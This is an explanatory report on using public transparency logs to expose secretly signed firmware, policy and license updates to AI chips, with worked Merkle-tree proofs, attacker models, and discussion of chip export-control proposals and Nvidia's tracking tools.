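# Transparency logs for AI chip firmware, policies and licenses

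## How a public log exposes secretly signed updates

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Each chip starts up under firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and accepts new firmware only with a valid digital signature from the vendor. Signed policy updates and licenses can reach a chip by the same route. A policy update changes the rules the chip enforces, such as limits on its location, networking or use. A license is a permission with an expiry date, and the chip stops or slows down without a valid one.

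Whoever controls the signing key controls the chips, and can treat some of them differently from the rest. A targeted update is validly signed but goes only to selected chips or customers, and those customers have no easy way to notice. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of what the signer has signed. Certificate Transparency, a family of such logs for website certificates, has been running for more than a decade. With a log for chips, the hardware would refuse any signed object that arrives without proof that it is in the log. Anyone who wanted to use a secret update would then have to publish evidence of it first.

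### What a signature proves

To sign a firmware file, the vendor runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value (32 bytes for SHA-256, the function used in all the examples below). Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The vendor then uses a secret key to compute a signature over the hash. The chip holds the matching public key, recomputes the hash from the file it received and checks the signature. If the check passes, someone able to use the secret key approved exactly that file.

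A valid signature does not prove that a release is honest. The design document of Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signed checksums, lists three other possibilities: a thief has the key, the vendor signed something by mistake, or somebody forced the vendor to sign. The owner of a chip also cannot learn from the signature whether anyone else received the same bytes, or what else the key has signed. *System Transparency Logging* (2021) notes that users of ordinary software cannot easily know whether they downloaded the same binary as everyone else. Rebuilding the binary from published source code helps, but users then need to know whether everyone sees the same source. A checksum on the download page does not solve the problem either, because a server that gives some users a different file can also give them a valid checksum for it, as Transparency.dev, Google's site on these logs,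 points out.

A vendor could be coerced into signing an update. Sigsum cites the 2016 San Bernardino case, in which the FBI asked Apple for what was essentially signed software for a few isolated users. *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argued at the time that every organisation that releases software faces the same risk.

There is also a well-documented case of stolen or misused signing credentials. Kaspersky, the security company that found the attack, reports in *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) that intruders placed backdoored copies of a computer maker's update tool, ASUS Live Update, on ASUS's own servers between June and November 2018. The copies carried legitimate ASUS signatures, which Kaspersky says is partly why the attack went unnoticed for so long. Over 57,000 Kaspersky users installed one, and the company guessed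 that there were more than a million victims in all. The attackers were interested in very few of them, and the malware picked out its real targets using a list of about 600 network-card addresses contained in the 200-odd samples.

The ShadowHammer update went out widely and selected its victims afterwards. An update sent only to its targets would be harder to catch, because a security company with tens of thousands of customers might never see a copy.

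### A tree of eight entries

The running example from here on is an invented vendor with 1,000,000 chips in the field, four firmware releases a year and one license per chip per month. It starts by logging only firmware, so after two years the log holds eight entries, `d0` to `d7`. Each entry is a small record, usually a hash of the signed object with a few identifying fields.

The log arranges these entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which every node is a hash of the two nodes below it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the two rules that most such logs follow, where `||` means joining two strings of bytes:

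```
leaf:  L = HASH(0x00 || entry)
node:  N = HASH(0x01 || left child || right child)
```

The leading byte keeps leaves and nodes apart. Without it, an attacker could present two joined hashes as though they were an entry, and the sums would still come out right. Applied to the eight firmware releases, the rules give this tree:

```
                        R8
               /                  \
          N0-3                      N4-7
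         /     \                   /     \
     N0-1       N2-3           N4-5       N6-7
     /  \       /  \           /  \       /  \
    L0   L1    L2   L3        L4   L5    L6   L7
```

The root hash, `R8`, depends on every bit of every entry. If someone altered `d2`, `L2` would change, and with it `N2-3`, `N0-3` and `R8`. The log operator periodically signs a checkpoint, a short statement containing the log's name, size (here 8) and root hash. Each checkpoint commits the operator to the log's entire contents at that moment.

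Now a chip receives the sixth release, `d5`. The update comes with a checkpoint and an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that the chip needs in order to get from `d5` to the root. For `d5` the list is `[L4, N6-7, N0-3]`, and the chip computes:

```
L5    = HASH(0x00 || d5)
N4-5  = HASH(0x01 || L4   || L5)
N4-7  = HASH(0x01 || N4-5 || N6-7)
root  = HASH(0x01 || N0-3 || N4-7)
```

If the result equals the `R8` in the signed checkpoint, `d5` is in the log. The entry's position determines which side each supplied hash goes on. The chip reads the position's bits from right to left (5 is 101 in binary), putting the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. It can do this check without the other seven entries and without contacting the log. To pass off an unlogged file, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash, or get the log operator to sign a different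 root.

The proof shows that an entry is in the log at a given checkpoint, but not that it is the newest entry for that chip model. Valsorda acknowledges the same gap in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, where his example is a small log of encryption keys. A chip that must not go back to an old, vulnerable release needs a separate rule to prevent it.

### Adding entries, and what growth costs

In its third year the vendor publishes four more releases, `d8` to `d11`. The old tree stays intact as the left half of a larger one:

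```
R12 = HASH(0x01 || R8 || N8-11)
```

A verifier that kept the checkpoint for size 8 and now receives one for size 12 can use a consistency proof to check that the log operator hasn't changed or removed any of the first eight entries. Here the proof is a single hash, `N8-11`. The verifier hashes the `R8` it already holds together with `N8-11` and compares the result with `R12`. If the operator had changed or removed an old entry, it could not find a value of `N8-11` that would make the two match.

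This case is unusually easy because eight is a power of two. After the fourth year the log holds sixteen entries, and a proof from size 12 to size 16 takes three hashes: `N0-7`, `N8-11` and `N12-15`. The verifier recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three.

```
old root:  HASH(0x01 || N0-7 || N8-11)                              must equal R12
new root:  HASH(0x01 || N0-7 || HASH(0x01 || N8-11 || N12-15))      must equal R16
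```

Both lines use the same `N0-7` and `N8-11`, so the first twelve entries must be identical in both trees. The proof shows that one checkpoint extends another, but not that other people hold the same two checkpoints. An operator who shows the chip one history and everyone else another (a split view) would pass this test with both histories.

Doubling the log adds one level to the tree, so an inclusion proof in a log of N entries takes about log₂(N) hashes of 32 bytes each, and never more than log₂(N) with N rounded up to a power of two. In Laurie et al.'s seven-entry example, the first entry needs three hashes and the last needs two. Consistency proofs grow at the same rate, but their maximum is one hash higher.

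If our vendor logged only firmware, the log would have 40 entries after ten years, and a proof would take at most six hashes, or 192 bytes. If it also logged each license as a separate entry, a million chips with one license a month would add 12,000,000 entries a year.

| What the log holds | Entries | Hashes per inclusion proof | Bytes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two years of firmware | 8 | 3 | 96 |
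| Ten years of firmware | 40 | up to 6 | 192 |
| One year of licenses | 12,000,000 | about 24 | 768 |
| Ten years of licenses | 120,000,000 | about 27 | 864 |

So in the first year, a chip would receive at most 768 bytes of hashes with each license, or about 9 KB in total. To check inclusion without the tree, it would have to fetch all 12,000,000 leaf hashes, or 384 MB.

This efficiency made public logs practical. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, introduced the tree that Certificate Transparency later adopted in nearly the same form. Earlier designs chained each record to the one before, so an auditor had to go through every record in between. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimated that such a chain would need an 800 MB proof, while their prototype returned one of 3 KB. The prototype also logged 1,750 events a second on one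 processor core. At that rate, it could log a year of the vendor's licenses in under two hours, which suggests that the number of entries is not the hard part.

### Who checks what

A chip cannot do all of this alone. A working log needs five roles, each with its own checks.

- The signer, here the vendor, signs the hash of each object and submits it to the log. Before shipping, it must obtain an inclusion proof and verify it. It should also look for entries under its own key that it never made, a second job that Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design*, a worked example with a toaster as the device, gives to the vendor explicitly.
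- The log checks that each submission carries a valid signature from a key it recognises, appends the entry and publishes checkpoints. It does not judge whether the firmware is any good.
- A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. It asks for a consistency proof and signs the new checkpoint only if that checkpoint extends the old one. Its timestamped signature is a cosignature. Witnesses read no entries. They exist to make a split view difficult.
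- A monitor reads the entries and looks for any that should not exist. For firmware it compares the logged hashes with the releases that the vendor acknowledges, and it needs the actual files if anyone is to examine what they do.
- The verifying device, here the chip, checks three things before it installs or obeys anything: the vendor's signature on the object, the inclusion proof, and the signatures on the checkpoint, including enough cosignatures from witnesses it trusts.

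The chip can carry out all three checks offline because the signer collects the evidence beforehand and ships it with the update as a proof bundle. The documentation for one software library, pkg.go.dev's *proof* (2026), lists the bundle's contents as the entry's index, the inclusion hashes, the checkpoint and an optional field for extra data. A day-long log outage delays new releases, but chips can still verify old ones.

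Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four checks that people call "verifying a log": that an entry is in the log, that entries have only ever been added, that everyone sees the same entries, and that the entries themselves are honest. Someone who has done only some of these checks can easily believe they have done them all. Only the last concerns the firmware itself, and a log full of malicious releases could pass the first three for years.

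The roles need not belong to five organisations. A vendor might well run its own log. Möller's poster on Sigsum assumes an attacker who controls the signer's key, the distribution servers, the log and a few of the witnesses. The design can tolerate such an attacker, but it needs enough honest witnesses and at least one monitor outside the attacker's control.

### Detection, and its limits

Suppose someone with the vendor's signing key builds firmware that removes a usage limit, and wants it on 500 chips in one data centre. The signature will be valid, but the chips will refuse the file if the attacker ships it without logging it. Attaching the inclusion proof of a genuine release won't help, because the secret file has a different hash and the computation will end at the wrong root. Logging the file and then deleting the entry will also fail, because anyone who kept a checkpoint from before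 the deletion will ask for a consistency proof that the operator cannot produce.

According to Google's demo document, "Patched builds must be logged, or they are useless." The attacker must therefore either corrupt the log and enough witnesses to create a split view, or log the file publicly and hope that nobody looks. In the second case, anyone who checks the log might see, for example, five firmware entries in a year with four announced releases.

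The log doesn't record which chip received what, but an owner can get from it the complete list of everything that any chip would accept. If that list contains only one firmware hash for the owner's model and version, the other 500 chips had no different firmware to receive. Sigsum similarly defines security as a monitor's ability to discover every signed checksum that an end user would accept.

Logging does not prevent the attack. Möller states that the system does not stop someone from using a stolen key against users, and that it aims to detect such attacks and perhaps deter them. Laurie and his co-authors say the same about certificates and leave the remedy to existing ways of dealing with bad ones. The 500 chips in the example would install the logged firmware at once and keep running it until somebody noticed the log entry, worked out what it was and acted.

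How much a public log deters secret signing depends on the attacker. A vendor that values its reputation has a lot to lose from a permanent public entry it cannot explain, but a thief who needs only one afternoon inside a data centre and does not mind being discovered the following week has much less to lose. An unexplained entry also shows only that somebody used the key. Investigators would still have to establish whether that was a thief, an employee or the company's management acting under a secret order.

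A log is least effective against an attack that looks like an ordinary release. ShadowHammer's backdoored installers would have stood out in the log, provided ASUS kept a list of its own releases and compared it with the entries. If the intruders had instead put the backdoor and its list of targets into the source code of a planned release, the log would have shown one expected entry at the expected time, and every customer would have received identical bytes. Someone would then have had to inspect the code to find the backdoor. Google's demo document relies on reproducible builds for this, which anyone can repeat from the source with identical results, or on manual inspection where builds aren't reproducible. Even so, the log preserves evidence of which builds were affected.

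### Two conditions

Everything above assumes that the device requires an inclusion proof before it runs firmware. If a chip will run signed firmware without one, an attacker can leave a malicious update out of the log, and people who check the log will be falsely reassured. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes a weaker arrangement, in which phone owners have to check the log themselves. An owner who looks up an image signed with a stolen key can discover that it is missing, but only if they think to look. That may be reasonable for a careful phone user, but it is inadequate for a million chips in data centres, where the operator may be the one who wants to run the unlogged update.

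The other condition is that someone reads the log, because "tamper-evidence requires auditing", as Crosby and Wallach put it. Transparency.dev compares this to a shop's security cameras. If no one watches the footage, a thief can go undetected indefinitely, and if someone watches only after a stock count, the goods are already gone. Monitors also have to read every entry, including those that concern other people, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned all the matches.

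A Sigsum entry takes 128 bytes, so our vendor's 12,000,000 licenses a year come to about 1.5 GB, which fits on a laptop. The monitor also needs to know which entries to expect. For firmware, it needs a public list of the four releases each year. For licenses, it needs a rule that a program can apply to every entry.

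## Deciding which chip updates and which attackers to cover

Firmware belongs in the log first, because whoever controls the firmware controls every other check on the chip. There is a lot of it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia reportedly builds 10 to 40 small processor cores into each of the graphics processors (GPUs) it sells for AI. Other components in an AI server have their own firmware, often from different manufacturers. The network card, for example, can read the GPU's memory directly, so someone who got secret firmware onto the card might copy a customer's data without changing the GPU's firmware, and a log that covered only the GPU would show nothing unusual.

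### What else a chip accepts on a signature

Location checks can involve signed settings as well as code. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times how long the chip takes to return a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. The chip is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre are about a third slower and cables rarely run straight.

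If the server only reports what it measured, the chip's part is ordinary firmware. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also discusses chips that stop working when they cannot verify that they are near a trusted server. Such a chip needs a list of trusted servers and a limit on the response delay, and whoever signs the list could change it for a single customer.

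Usage rules raise the same problem. They might cap the computing used for one AI model, or the number of chips that can work together. Licenses differ mainly in how often they are renewed.

| Signed object | Likely signer | What a secret version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, for the chip and the components around it | The maker of each component | Remove any other check, copy data or stop the chip |
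| Location settings | Vendor or regulator | Pass a smuggled chip, or stop one that is where it should be |
| Usage rules | Vendor, regulator or a group of signers | Lift a limit for one customer or tighten it for another |
| Licenses | Regulator or vendor | Keep a stolen or smuggled chip running |
| Debug permissions | Vendor | Let someone load code that nobody signed |

The vendor in the running example signs everything itself. In most of the proposals below, someone else would hold at least one of the signing keys, so a monitor would need to know what to expect from each signer.

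### Licensing through firmware

Offline licensing requires a chip to get a new license periodically but not to stay connected to the issuer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licenses to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computing. The main use would be for chips exported to places where theft or resale is likely.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a vendor could send to chips already in the field. It works like this:

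1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this particular chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another license.

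Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. To record used licenses, the chip needs memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests spare one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. At one fuse per license, our vendor's monthly licenses would use 60 fuses in five years, so a chip might have enough for monthly licenses but not for weekly ones.

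The chip reads the regulator's public key from its firmware, which the vendor signs. The vendor could therefore issue a build that contains a different license key or never checks for a license. Anyone who logged only the licenses would miss this, the easiest way around them.

Petrie argues that the vendor probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because it has a commercial interest in the decision, though it could distribute licenses that a regulator approves. He estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support the scheme within a year if they had firmware signature checks, protection against rollback to old versions and secure memory. Based on Nvidia's public documentation, he thought its H100 chip had all three. His figure was an estimate of engineering time, not a schedule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes enforcement embedded in hardware as largely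 theoretical.

### Off-switches in the chip itself

A license check in firmware is a single point of failure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each controlling logic that the chip needs to work. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, which returns a license valid only for that number. The block checks the license's signature and adds to its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

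The blocks have the authorizer's public key wired into the circuit, so a firmware update can't swap the key, as it could in the firmware design. Presumably nobody could replace it after a theft of the matching private key either. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys and by requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

Logging these licenses individually looks impractical. In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which makes 2 billion licenses a day, or 730 billion a year. (His five-year total, 36 trillion, is ten times the product of these factors, but the error does not affect his argument.) At Sigsum's 128 bytes per entry, a year's licenses would take about 93 TB, compared with 1.5 GB for our vendor's monthly licenses. Logging one entry per chip per day, covering that day's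 licenses, would reduce this to 47 GB. The blocks would then need a way to check a license against a batch, and Petrie's transistor budget covers little beyond a signature check.

A more basic problem is that a log doesn't record when someone declines to sign, which is how an off-switch works. If the authorizer quietly stops renewing one customer's licenses, no suspicious entry appears. A monitor could notice the missing renewals only if the entries let it tell which chips or customers the licenses were for.

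### Updates that an owner cannot refuse

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, go furthest of the proposals. Petrie and colleagues would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out. It could produce signed statements about the chip's activity, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, and the power to set them could rest with the chip's owner, a group of states, or something in between.

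To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, for example every three months, which is also our vendor's release schedule. An owner who distrusts a new release can normally stay on the old one for a while and see what others find. Under this rule, the owner could wait at most three months before the chip stopped working.

Petrie and Aarne describe how such updates might work. The processor would accept an update only with signatures from k out of n authorized parties, so no party could impose restrictions alone. Minor changes to settings might need fewer signatures than a new system image. Operators of chips with no internet connection could carry updates to them by hand. Each chip would also need periodic licenses, each stating the oldest firmware version it allowed, so an operator who ignored an update would eventually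 run out of valid licenses.

An update could also change who approves later updates. Changes to the list of approvers are therefore worth logging separately and watching closely, since a single secret change could permanently give control of the chip to a different group.

### None of these designs includes a public log

Petrie's 2024 design relies on secure keys, version checks and inspections. It has no public log of what the regulator or the vendor signs. In the off-switch paper, Petrie defends against key theft with shared control of keys, hardware security modules and separate keys for separate batches. The update procedure in Petrie and Aarne requires several signatures but does not require anyone to publish them.

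The omission makes sense given whom the designs are mainly meant to stop. The typical attacker in the off-switch paper is a clandestine project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. That makes the chip owner the suspect and assumes the signer can be trusted, whereas a transparency log is meant for cases where the signer might misbehave. FlexHEGs are meant for states that don't trust each other, so they try to guard against both owners and signers. Requiring several signatures stops any one signer from acting alone. But if an update needs three signatures out of five, three parties could still approve a targeted update without the other two hearing of it. With a log, the other two would at least see the entry.

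Petrie and Aarne would like signers to be able to prove that they did *not* sign a given update, and they think this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A log is an easier alternative. If chips refuse unlogged updates, it matters much less whether a signature exists outside the log, because it can't be used against them.

Press accounts of Nvidia's monitoring tools don't mention a public log of signed firmware. This is only weak evidence that no such log exists, since a vendor could publish one without reporters covering it.

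### The backdoor dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Its public notice contained no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following month David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that building in backdoors or kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

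Outsiders have no good way to check Nvidia's denial. Even if it was accurate, it could only describe the chips and firmware as they were at the time, and a later signed update could add a feature that was absent then. A log would let Nvidia support part of its denial by showing that no chip that enforced the log could have accepted a secret update since the log began, but it would provide no evidence about the hardware.

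Nvidia has since introduced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that, at launch, customers chose whether to install the software, which could show where each GPU was operating but could not disable one. According to Jacobs, Nvidia left out the ability to disable GPUs to head off concerns about backdoors and kill switches. Jacobs doubts that an optional tool could do much about smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

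On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, certain overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI must use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for US Commerce Department audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that the company had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it included or what would happen to a provider that refused.

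The part of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence that runs on the customer's servers is open source and only reads data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), so customers can inspect what it collects. The platform checks each GPU's firmware using Nvidia's certificates and verification service, and against reference values that Nvidia publishes for particular firmware versions, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. This should catch firmware that Nvidia did not approve. It would not catch a special build approved by somebody at Nvidia who could also issue matching reference values. A customer worried about this would need to see everything Nvidia has approved, which a transparency log is meant to show.

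### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. By early December 2026 it was close to passing. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China's access to chips. Congress had yet to vote on the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

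The act may not require any signed update. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chips themselves among the acceptable methods. Signals are the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review, whose reporting Infobae draws on. Only signals would clearly give a log something to cover. The act provides for finding chips but not for switching them off.

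Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, wants to go further. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* reported that his original 2025 idea already included preventing chips from starting up in restricted countries. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses for operating advanced chips. Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its license before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that a chip would need a valid license to run at all. Both accounts are based on the same interview, but the difference matters because a chip that needs a license only to connect could still work offline. Under either version, a monthly requirement would give someone in Washington a regular opportunity to refuse a foreign customer.

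Supporters of tracking can point to real smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. It also quotes a researcher who says shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. Chips that can prove their location would greatly help export-control officers, who are too few to follow these shipments through shell companies.

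Industry groups doubt that the requirements are needed and that the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called them unproven and potentially unworkable in March 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, the Information Technology Industry Council has argued that the bills could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that diversion was negligible. But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing. Infobae notes that Nvidia has not confirmed this. The November announcement makes it harder to claim that the requirements are infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that the tool works against smugglers.

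Foreign buyers have a different worry, which is that their data centre will stop if a license fails to arrive, and they may have no vote in the country that withheld it. TecnoAndroid observes that European cloud providers also face practical questions about how the new checks will work. Nvidia has not said what method an audit will use. But Petrie suggests that chips with license checks might be exportable to customers who can't legally buy them now. Whether buyers should accept that trade depends partly on how far they can verify what the controls do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that one country can enforce export controls on chips that other countries don't trust, but argues that openness about the mechanism would probably still be valuable.

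### Five attackers

The table assumes that chips refuse unlogged updates and that someone reads the log.

| Attacker | Without a log | What a log changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the signing key | Signs any update and sends it to chosen chips | Must publish an entry that the vendor knows it never made | The update works until someone reacts |
| Rogue insider | Signs a separate build, or hides a backdoor in a planned release | A separate build appears as an extra entry | The planned release looks normal |
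| Vendor under a secret order | Signs a build for a few customers and says nothing | The build needs a public entry, so outsiders can ask about it | The law may forbid the vendor to answer |
| Vendor and log operator together | Same as above | They must show the victims a separate history and get witnesses to cosign it | Enough witnesses may be corrupt or under orders too |
| Someone in control of the download server | Withholds new releases or serves old ones, but cannot forge a signature | Owners can see that a newer release exists | Chips still accept old releases unless they have rollback protection |

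A log is most useful against a stolen key, because the legitimate signer knows what it has signed and can recognize entries it didn't sign. Suppose a regulator stops licensing 10,000 smuggled chips, and a thief with the license key starts licensing them again. The log would gain 10,000 entries a month for licenses the regulator never issued. Without a log, the regulator might believe for years that the chips no longer worked.

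Whether the log exposes an insider's attack depends on where in the process they work. Petrie mentions that a bribed employee might create a modified firmware version or introduce a backdoor. Someone with access to the signing system but not the source code would probably have to make a separate build, which the log would expose. A programmer who can get a change past code review doesn't need access to the signing system.

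The best-documented case of a vendor under an order is the San Bernardino iPhone case, though that order was not secret. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the shooters by providing signed software that removed the obstacles to guessing the passcode. The order specified that the software should carry the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone, which made it a targeted update in the sense used here. Apple fought the order in court, and the government dropped the case in March after the FBI got into the phone with outside help.

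People could argue about that order because they knew about it. If it had been secret and Apple had complied, there might have been no trace of it outside Apple, the court and the FBI. If iPhones had accepted only logged software, Apple would have had to publish an entry for the software the order required. The public would have seen only a hash and a few identifying fields, and confidentiality law might have kept Apple from explaining them. Even so, a security researcher who noticed a release that Apple had never announced could have asked about that specific entry. An agency that anticipated this might ask for a subtler change, such as a rule in everyone's firmware that acts only on certain chips, and log entries would have to be designed with that in mind.

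A log run by the vendor adds little protection against such an order, because the same court can order the vendor to keep two versions of the log. Moving the log to a separate company in the same country doesn't help much more. The protection comes from witnesses the court can't compel, and this should influence which witnesses are chosen.

An attacker who controls only the download server is the least serious case, and a log adds little protection there beyond what the signature already provides. The danger is greater when the attacker can also get files signed, as happened in ShadowHammer.

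The table does not include the chip's owner. An owner with physical access might disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common kind of physical attack on start-up checks. Anyone who can skip the signature check this way can probably skip a log check too, and no entry will appear in the log. A vendor that is mainly worried about attacks by its customers should spend money on tamper resistance before building a log.

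### What a log of updates cannot reveal

**Flaws in the silicon.** A hardware backdoor is built into the chip, so it need not appear in any update. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging them to look for unauthorized changes. Sampling works well if every chip has the backdoor, but less well if only a few do. Suppose 500 of our vendor's million chips have been altered. Inspectors who imaged 1,000 chips at random would have a 39% chance of finding at least one altered chip, and they would need to image about 6,000 for a 95% chance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding oversight inside the factory and randomly assigning chips to testing facilities. An attacker would then also have to corrupt the production equipment and the random assignment, and hope that the altered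 chips escaped the final sample. The report judges this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, but nobody has yet run such a regime for AI chips, so that judgement is untested.

**Boot code fixed in the chip.** The first code a chip runs is usually permanent. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia GPU security, traces the chip's attestation (its signed report of the firmware it is running) back to this code. A certificate from Nvidia identifies the chip and corresponds to the immutable boot code. The chip then combines a secret fused into it with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs the report. A verifier who trusts the report therefore trusts code that no update log covers. The vendor could publish the boot code once for each chip generation, and researchers could compare it with what they extract from real chips. If the boot code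 were malicious, though, the chip's own report could not be relied on to reveal it, because the report depends on that code.

**Unsigned debug access.** Many processors have a debug port that engineers use to test and repair the chip. Anyone who can open that port without a signature can change what the chip is running without an update. The vendor can prevent this by disabling the port before sale, or by requiring a signed permission that names the chip and expires. These permissions belong in the log with the other signed objects, but they are easy to forget because few people outside the engineering department know they exist.

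**A backdoor in openly logged firmware** would not show up as a discrepancy in the log, because every customer receives the same file and the log records it correctly. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the guarantee processor to be fully open source, so that mutually suspicious states can each inspect it. Petrie and Aarne note that accelerator designs are generally proprietary. Auditors would find firmware on such a chip harder to verify than firmware on a small processor built for inspection. Outsiders may have only the binary to examine, and may not have even that if the vendor encrypts the file.

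## Choosing a log system

A chip vendor can base its log on an existing system. Logs for website certificates and software packages already hold billions of entries, far more than the vendor in the running example would produce. These systems differ most in what keeps the log operator honest, which matters a great deal for chips because they often can't go online to check.

### Certificate Transparency and the promise to log

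A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls a domain, has signed a certificate for it. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. In late August an Iranian user asked about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google used. This exposed the certificate, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

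Certificate Transparency gives everyone a complete list of what an authority's keys have signed, which DigiNotar did not have even for its own keys. The authority sends each certificate to a log before issuing it, and the log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours for the older logs. The authority puts promises from at least two logs into the certificate, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without them. Website owners want certificates within seconds, and the promise means they don't have to wait for the next update of the log's tree.

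A promise is weaker than an inclusion proof because the log can break it. Laurie and colleagues explain that anyone who has seen a promise can later ask for an inclusion proof, and a log that cannot supply one has misbehaved, but by then the browser has already accepted the certificate. They also concede that their design does not prevent a split view, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

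The gap is worse for chips. Suppose an attacker has both the vendor's signing key and the log's key, and wants to put secret firmware on 500 chips. If the chips accept promises, the attacker can sign the firmware and a promise to log it, then never add the entry. Witnesses can't check a promise, and only those 500 chips receive it. The chips are now running the attacker's software, so they are unlikely to check whether the entry was added. If the chips require an inclusion proof, the attacker needs a checkpoint for a tree that contains the secret entry. The attacker can forge one with the log's key, but witnesses would not cosign it unless the log had shown them the same tree. The vendor releases firmware four times a year, so it has time to wait for a proof.

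Certificate Transparency is also changing how its logs store and deliver their trees. The older logs answer each request from a database. A tile-based log publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each holding up to 256 entries or hashes. A full tile never changes, so any web server or cache can deliver it. A monitor would download 46,875 files of 256 entries each to read a year of our vendor's licenses. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* argues that these static files make logs easier to start and cheaper to maintain.

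Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that also runs logs, tried the design for a year and reported in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) that it could run huge, reliable logs with comparatively modest resources. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) adds that the design eliminates the delay between promising to log a certificate and logging it, since the log enters the certificate before it replies. Chrome's rules still allow logs a delay of up to a minute.

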